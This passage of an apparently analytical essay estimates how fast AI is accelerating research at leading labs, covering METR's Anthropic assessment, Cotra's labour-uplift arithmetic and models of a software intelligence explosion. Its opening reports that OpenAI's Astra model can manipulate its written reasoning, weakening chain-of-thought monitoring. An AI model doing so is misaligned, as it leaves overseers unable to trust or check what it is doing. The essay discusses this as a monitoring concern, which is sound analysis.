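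More capable models also need stronger safeguards, however, and Astra's own abilities triggered the second restriction. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A main way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable, because Astra can manipulate its written reasoning and newer models can do some complex tasks without writing any. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. If he is right about monitoring, the wait for safety checks could grow as models improve, unless methods for checking them improve as quickly.

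### Getting a system into use

The Bun port took 11 days, and another 34 passed before Anthropic's coding tool began using it, even though nobody had to learn anything new. If the port had taken one day, the whole process would have taken 35 days instead of 45. Better agents would have made fewer mistakes, which might have justified a shorter trial, though at least one of the port's faults affected only the released version.

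Adoption takes longer when people have to change how they work. OpenAI's researchers had advantages such as early access to the best models and expert colleagues, but the typical researcher still took months, until mid-August, to go from modest use of coding agents at the start of the year to daily use. That is fairly quick for a large change in working habits. Attendance fell at the regular sessions that several teams had held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

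Other companies have to change more to get the full benefit of AI agents. AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* sets a goal of using agents to make the company's engineers ten times as productive "over time". AMD expects this to require changes to its workflows, leadership and culture, and to how it organises its data and records what its staff know. The article describes plans and gives no date, so it is weak evidence about how long such changes take. It does suggest that even a large technology company can't get the full benefit just by buying access to agents.

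A superintelligent system could reduce the work of adoption by learning a company's existing habits instead of requiring employees to learn new ones. It could read years of records in a day and answer every employee's questions at once. But adoption would still depend on decisions by people outside the company. A bank could rewrite its payment software quickly, but card networks and other banks will test their connections to it on their own schedules, and its regulator may want to watch the system run for several months.

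### Systems that stay inside the company

The argument that physical and social delays will dominate is strongest when a project needs a new data centre, a new chip or the cooperation of many outsiders. Each of these can take a year or more, and the evidence that AI can shorten them is mostly about design. A schedule of weeks looks unrealistic for such projects, even with a perfect design on the first day.

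The usual reply is that the first important systems won't need any of this. An AI company could build a team of research agents for its own use, with a model it has already trained and chips it already owns. It would have no customers to persuade, and its staff already work with agents every day. On the estimates above, 10,000 agents would use a small part of the company's computing power unless it ran them at top speed.

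This reply is convincing for construction and most of the social delays. It is much weaker for safety, because OpenAI's pause affected work inside the company. The agents in the July incident were in a test environment, and OpenAI warns that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A company could ignore such risks and move faster, but another incident might then force a longer stop. The reply also covers only systems built on an existing model, since a project that includes a new frontier model still has to wait for the training run.

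It seems possible to put an internal system built on an existing model into use in several weeks. If the engineering takes two weeks and a trial takes 34 days, as with Bun, the system would be in use after about seven weeks, most of them spent on the trial. This assumes that the safety work happens alongside the engineering and the trial.

Physical limits matter again if the company wants a much larger system. At 2 megawatts for every 10,000 agents, a gigawatt of power could run about 5 million agents. At the GB300's top speed, the same gigawatt could run only about 73,000. To run more at that speed, the company would have to build more data centres or wait for better chips.

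## How much faster AI research has become inside the leading companies

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks on their own open-source projects when they could use AI tools. Afterwards they still believed the tools had cut their time by about 20 percent.

A follow-up that METR began later that year suggested a speedup instead. Programmers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took about 4 percent less, which could easily be chance. By then many programmers were keeping tasks out of the study if they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the measured speedup is likely too low.

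The leading AI companies publish counts of code, agents and experiments, along with surveys of their staff. Anthropic has also let METR examine its internal data.

### What Anthropic counts

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. This figure doesn't measure how much time engineers save, because an engineer can spend as long describing and checking a program as she would have spent writing it herself.

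The eightfold rise in code per engineer is closer to a measure of output. According to Anthropic, code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Given this timing, AI probably caused the rise. But some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to that job for four years, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

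Even so, Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions the extra code implies a labour uplift above 2. A simple model of this kind is

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s, where s is the share of their time that engineers used to spend on coding. Output doubles if coding took a third of their time and rises 2.8-fold if it took half. The model accounts for each extra line being worth less than the last, but it assumes that the new code is as good as the old. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on whether it is, though many think Claude's code was worse in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

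Surveys give higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

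The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much lower the true figure could be. The programmers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%, so they overestimated its benefit by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.8). If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their estimate of 4 should be about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 4 for the true figure to be 1.

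Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) had serious doubts about the survey because of its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. A biased survey can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on what the company asks.

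Self-reported uplift has risen quickly. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. By November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. These figures come from different groups answering different questions, so the sixfold rise is a very rough estimate. But if people exaggerate about as much as they did before, most of the rise must be real.

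Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a task without an engineer having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges these sessions, and the mix of tasks changes as engineers learn what to hand over. If engineers gave Claude harder problems as it improved, which seems likely, the figures understate the improvement.

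### What OpenAI counts

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Popular AI pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that this figure measures only how long the agents ran, in units of eight hours. Since 3.1 × 8 is about 25 hours, it is roughly equivalent to each researcher keeping one agent running day and night. Kahn described it as more than three days of research output per human day, but it counts all running time equally, whether or not the agents produced anything useful.

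Spending also varies widely around the average. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If the heaviest users are getting good value, the typical researcher could still gain a lot by learning to work as they do. But much of the extra spending may go to attempts that add little.

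OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This count is more informative than agent time, because experiments are a direct input to discoveries. But a researcher can run twice as many experiments on the same chips by making each one half as large, and small runs can miss methods that work best at scale. The record also came just after OpenAI paused some training and moved chips away from its Astra models, which may have left more chips than usual for experiments.

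The November figures on task success are harder to dismiss and less favorable. Agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. The training-run result is encouraging for a project's critical path, because an agent that notices a fault at 3 a.m. can save most of a night.

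OpenAI's 46 percent figure is compatible with METR's time horizon of about a week for the leading models, because METR's tasks are more clearly specified and METR times people who are new to the project. An OpenAI researcher might do in three hours what takes a newcomer days. OpenAI's figure is the better guide to how much of its research the company can hand over to AI.

At a 46 percent success rate, agents can't yet do long chains of such tasks unaided. If each task succeeded independently, an agent would complete five in a row without help about 2 percent of the time. People therefore still step in often. In the September figures, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention may take a researcher only five minutes, but if the agent gets stuck at seven in the evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning,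 the project loses 14 hours.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the later figures because humans still direct the work, and high-level planning still made up very little of what researchers handed to agents. OpenAI also cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity, since research has many possible bottlenecks.

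In its November update, OpenAI separates inputs, such as agent use and researchers' time, from outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and scores on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Only the ECI scores measure the goal of the research, which is better models. METR's assessment of Anthropic relies on a similar index.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

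METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses much more internal data than any outsider had previously described. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

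METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. It had benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before that:

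acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models are now rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if the scores had been rising by 10 points a year, they would now be rising by 19.

The interval covers statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. From all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

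The most important alternative estimate includes models from all developers, which reduces the acceleration to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one. The choice of estimate matters because an acceleration of 1.4 implies a much smaller labour uplift than 1.9 does.

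Progress may instead have jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. One unusually successful model would make a company look, for a while, as if it had permanently sped up. Mowshowitz thinks people could reasonably have seen a single jump in the scores of Anthropic's public models, but that the unreleased models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. These later models weaken the case for a single jump, though a year is a short time to establish a new trend.

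Most of the tasks behind the index have clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks. METR is uncertain how closely the scores track ability in messier real-world work. The acceleration is therefore limited evidence about building large coordinated systems, which requires many decisions that benchmarks don't measure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

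Models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

AI research may also have sped up because researchers found an easier route to progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, which let developers improve models more for the same research effort. If researchers gained many promising new ideas to pursue in 2025, they would have progressed faster for a time even without AI agents.

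A different objection concerns chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute, which also pays for the experiments, is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

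software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both rise to four times their old trend, software progress also becomes four times faster, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms. If AI supplied 80 percent of labour's contribution, its share of the whole gain would be 44 percent. Tadepalli's own estimate also puts AI's share below half once the additional research compute is counted.

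His argument works only if research compute has been growing faster than it used to, because steady growth, however rapid, would already have contributed to the earlier pace. He infers the extra growth from Anthropic's incentives, which is reasonable, but a chip shortage could have prevented the company from acting on them. If Anthropic did buy more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the resulting speedup. But for a company that can't get more chips, only the direct effect counts, so his lower share would be the better guide.

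METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. Most of the speedup so far therefore comes from people and agents working together, which fits OpenAI's figures on human interventions. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

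### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of the bottlenecks. The finding that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead is therefore one of the hardest for outsiders to assess.

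The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if Anthropic published it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very unsure how to combine it. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February survey is some evidence of its independence, but METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

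Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and improving safety. The check would not have changed the estimate of 1.9, but it might have helped outsiders judge how much of the research compute contributes to the progress the index measures.

METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

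The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

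Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's interval is so wide that models on either side of the threshold would look the same. The public wording accurately described the central estimate but gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin. Since then, Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

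The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's published estimate six weeks before METR's report was at least 1.5.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers, and concludes that the labour uplift may be about 10. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Each of the three steps in her calculation depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

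AI capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose each of these used to triple every year, so that effective compute grew 9-fold. At twice that pace, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If training compute still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which used to take three years. Doubling the overall pace would therefore require algorithms to improve three times as fast.

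More generally, if training compute supplied a share c of the earlier progress and overall progress is now T times as fast,

software acceleration = (T − c) / (1 − c)

If T is 2, this gives 3 when c is one half and 2.5 when c is one third. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speedup is uncertain and AI may not account for all of it.

In the second step, she assumes the Cobb-Douglas formula, with about equal weights for experimental compute and labour. Under that formula, if experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour must grow by the square of the speedup, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

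Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies hired enough people and bought enough chips to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Leaving chips aside, suppose labour had to grow by 50 percent a year to maintain the old pace. At three times that pace, companies use up a year and a half's worth of ideas in six months, so labour has to grow by a factor of 1.5^1.5, or 1.84, in that time. Hiring at the old rate increases labour by a factor of only 1.5^0.5, or 1.22. AI has to make up the difference, so an uplift that began at 9 would have to reach about 13.5 after six months. Cotra doesn't use these particular numbers, but she adjusts her range of 4 to 9 upwards to roughly 10.

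She notes that this closely matches the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. The match gives her calculation some support, because one figure comes from benchmark scores and the other from the staff's impressions of their own work. But both figures are imprecise enough that they could agree by chance. If the staff overestimated their gains as much as the programmers in the 2025 trial did, the corrected uplift would be 8-fold, still within the range of her calculation.

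The result depends heavily on METR's figures. The table shows the results of her first two steps under different readings of those figures, assuming that training compute supplied half of the earlier progress. "Share due to AI" is the fraction of the acceleration above 1 that AI caused. For example, with an acceleration of 1.9 and a share of 80 percent, AI alone would have produced an acceleration of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

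| Overall acceleration | Share due to AI | Software acceleration due to AI | Labour uplift before the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 80% | 3.9 | 15 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 80% | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 80% | 1.6 | 2.7 |

METR's central figures give an uplift of 6, which the third step might raise to 8 or 9. The lower estimate of the acceleration gives an uplift of about 2.7, close to the March survey's estimate after correcting for overconfidence. An uplift of 10 is therefore quite possible, but one a third as large would also fit evidence that METR takes seriously.

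How labour and computing power combine matters as much. For software progress to go three times as fast, Cotra's formula requires 9 times the labour. Greenblatt's, which gives labour slightly more weight, requires about 7.4 times. If computing power has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, it takes 27 times the labour. If the two have equal weights but replace each other less easily, with an exponent of −0.4, it takes 22 times. Anyone who thinks computing power is a serious bottleneck must therefore believe that AI has already given Anthropic's researchers an enormous uplift, that METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, or that something besides labour caused it.

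Davidson concludes that the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument are wrong. In one such version, with an exponent of −1 and equal weights, extra labour alone could never have tripled the pace of software progress. He still thinks milder bottlenecks could matter later. Tadepalli's objection weakens Davidson's conclusion about the strongest versions, because additional chips would have raised the maximum pace. In Cotra's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to the old trend halves the required labour uplift, from 9 to 4.5.

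Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times faster, living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She warns against imagining it as ten people in place of one, since ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this uplift by hiring any number of people. The uplift is more relevant to engineering time than a tenfold increase in the number of agents would be, because faster workers can also speed up steps that have to happen in order.

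In the 12-month example, a tenfold uplift of this kind would shorten the 8 months of design, coding and debugging to about 24 days. The other 4 months would stay the same, so the project would take 4.8 months. At the lowest uplift in the table, 2.7, it would take 7 months. The almost fourfold uncertainty about Cotra's figure therefore changes the length of the project by only about two months. METR doesn't estimate how much faster each stage of model training has become, so its report can't show whether Anthropic has also begun to shorten the other 4 months.

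### Looking for the speedup in discoveries

If researchers really get several times as much done, the world should eventually see more discoveries. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. Unlike the company figures, these records don't depend on researchers' opinions of their own productivity, and anybody can check them.

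In cybersecurity, a count of discoveries would overstate how much AI has shortened the time needed to make a system secure. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Finding vulnerabilities has clearly become faster, but somebody still has to repair each one, and Anthropic says that patching is now the slow step in cyber defence.

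Rare discoveries are harder to use as a measure of research speed. In a field that averages ten important results a year, chance alone will often produce 7 or 13, so a single good year is weak evidence that research has sped up. The results also differ in importance. If AI makes small improvements easier, researchers may publish many more of them while the rate of major advances stays the same, and simply counting results would make this look like an acceleration.

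Of the three fields, algorithms are the closest to AI research. Public contests, such as the one to train a small NanoGPT model as quickly as possible, record each improvement and its date, and METR has sorted that contest's contributions by whether people or agents made them. But contestants work with public models and limited computing power, while Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models and keep their best methods secret. The trend in public algorithms could therefore be flat even if Anthropic had a tenfold uplift. A rising trend would show that AI can speed up this kind of work, but not how much it has sped it up at Anthropic. Anthropic's own estimates of its algorithmic progress, which METR saw and Anthropic redacted, would test Cotra's estimate most directly.

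## Whether the gains compound

If AI cuts the time needed to build a large coordinated system from twelve months to six, and every later system also takes six, the speedup has happened only once. The gains compound if each finished system helps build the next one faster, so that the second takes five months and the third four.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the difference with a toy model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

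If the later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and a little over one month. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before. In the faster version, each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the previous one, so even an endless series of doublings would finish within eight months. Physical limits rule that out, so the returns must fall eventually, though software could improve enormously before then.

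### How the loop works

Cunningham and colleagues model the loop as it works in today's companies, where people and AI share the research. When algorithmic efficiency rises, a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability, so the same compute produces a more capable model. With that model, the company gets more research done, which raises efficiency again.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capabilities raises the flow of new improvements by 0.25 percent. Through the loop, 1 percent more efficiency then adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 percent to the flow. Efficiency also affects the flow directly, because past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. If that adds another 0.3 percent,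 the total elasticity is 0.8:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capabilities × effect of capabilities on new improvements)

With human labour and computing power fixed, acceleration sustains itself if this total is above 1. If efficiency doubles and the monthly flow of improvements doubles too, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the flow less than doubles, growth slows. The table shows the three possible paths, using invented elasticities and a first doubling that takes six months.

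| Total elasticity | Growth path | Months for each of four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Progress fades | 6.0, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 |
| 1.0 | Steady exponential growth | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 |
| 1.3 | Progress keeps accelerating | 6.0, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 |

In this example, the total rises from 0.8 to 1.3 if capabilities become twice as useful for research. It can also fall again. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, causing temporary "growth spurts". If AI improves only the processes that use half of the computing power, the total computing power needed can at most halve, as in Amdahl's law. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip.

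Revenue from better models also pays for more chips and data, which can make progress accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave this revenue effect out of their calculation, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### The 15 percent threshold

To compare the condition with data, they rewrite it as a product of three quantities:

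return to research × research gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. One study set the return to 1 because it found that efficiency was tripling every year and that staff and chips were growing at about the same rate.

The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, each increase in training compute by a factor of about 2.7 went with a gain of 6.5 points, or 4.5 points per doubling. If better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, acceleration sustains itself when one more point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's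 research at least 15 percent more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave no uplift then and a fourfold uplift by the time of Anthropic's 2026 staff survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

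The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their uplift. If they overestimated it as much as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, the gain falls to about 6 percent. The survey covered only people's work, which is one part of research effort. The calculation also combines figures for different models, since the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview and the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead.

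However, an average can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the uplift grew from 1 to 1.5 over the first 10 points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last 6. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but the gain over the last 6 points would be about 18 percent per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

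The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Published figures for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of developing a model. The table shows what each figure would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
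|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, a gain of 9 percent would mean acceleration was already sustaining itself. The finding that companies are below the threshold therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

The gain can also be estimated from companies' spending. If a company divides its budget well, the gain per point should equal the share of its research spending that goes to running AI agents, multiplied by how much one more point improves the agents' work. Cunningham and colleagues use older studies to estimate that improvement at 15 to 30 percent. Even at 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold.

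### What a doubling of progress would change

METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is a better basis for estimating the uplift than a staff survey. Cotra used this finding to estimate an uplift of about 10, much closer to the twelvefold gain that the threshold requires over 16 points.

But Anthropic's models had also improved by then. If the latest ones were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the required gain would be nearly 22-fold. An uplift of 10 also applies only to labour. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort. A doubling of progress, averaged over the whole period, would still leave Anthropic well below the threshold.

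The most recent data could be different. With the same equal weights, a rise in labour uplift from 4 to 10 would pass the threshold if the models gained fewer than three points in that time. But the 4 and the 10 come from different methods, so this calculation can't establish whether the threshold was passed.

The finding also makes the return to research harder to estimate. The value of 1 comes from a period of fairly steady growth, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect their method to work once AI has disrupted that growth. Anthropic would need to measure how much its research effort, including agents and experiments, has grown since that period.

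METR's result leaves open whether faster progress will lead to further acceleration. Agents could have given researchers a large one-time boost that fades as ideas get harder to find. A new training technique can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. The data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models, which made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

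Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. He uses the ratio of the research productivity an improvement adds to the productivity lost because the next improvement is harder. The loop amplifies itself when this ratio is above 1, just as an epidemic grows when its reproduction number is above 1. A company with a ratio below 1 can still progress quickly by hiring more people and buying more chips, while one with a ratio just above 1 may show no unusual progress for some time. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure both the added and the lost productivity over several generations of models.

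The time between generations matters too, because an improvement has to reach a working successor before it can help produce the next improvement. If the ratio is 1.5 and each generation takes four months, a gain can grow at most about 3.4-fold in a year, however much research the company does in between. Compounding gains can therefore still be too slow to shorten a project from years to weeks.

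Measurements at one company could also miss a feedback loop that runs through several companies. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to a further improvement 70 percent as large at the same company and one 40 percent as large at the other. Each round of improvements would be smaller than the last if either company were isolated, but the total across both companies would grow by 10 percent each round.

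### What past software research implies

Forethought starts from a later stage, when AI can do all AI research. The outcome then depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Cunningham and colleagues set this same return to research to 1.

At that stage, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Today the feedback is weaker. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by a little under 0.6 percent, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

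The report collects estimates of r from several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's yearly improvement of 28 percent by the roughly 7 percent yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition more relevant than the other specific fields, but its plausible values of r range from 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates largely leave out improvements made after the main training run and entirely new capabilities, each of which might double r. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4, before allowing for a fixed supply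 of chips.

Chan and colleagues calculate the effect of such returns using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. After full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about three quarters as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But two of the three estimates have 90 percent intervals that extend below 1, and with returns below 1, progress would slow down instead.

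An r below 1 could still allow a burst of progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, and progress would continue to slow after that.

The main objection to these estimates is that computing power grew throughout the period they cover. Researchers had more chips for experiments every year, so counting only researchers attributes to them some progress that came from the extra chips. Larger training runs also made new methods worth trying, and the easiest discoveries at each new scale had not yet been made. A company with a fixed stock of chips would get neither benefit. Chan and colleagues agree that the growth in computing power biases r upward, and Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes the threshold.

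Cunningham and colleagues construct an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as training compute allows, so capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stops growing. They also suggest that the real case may be less severe, because researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academics already do. This is plausible, but the historical data can't show how quickly a leading company would find such methods.

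Training time is another obstacle. Forethought suggests that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain for a more capable model. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But the company would give up some capability in each generation to get the next one sooner, and r would have to stay high enough to make up for that.

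### Cheaper workers and workers that can do more

Measuring software quality with a single number assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by that logic, enough first-year students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures. He separates efficiency, how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already handle, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

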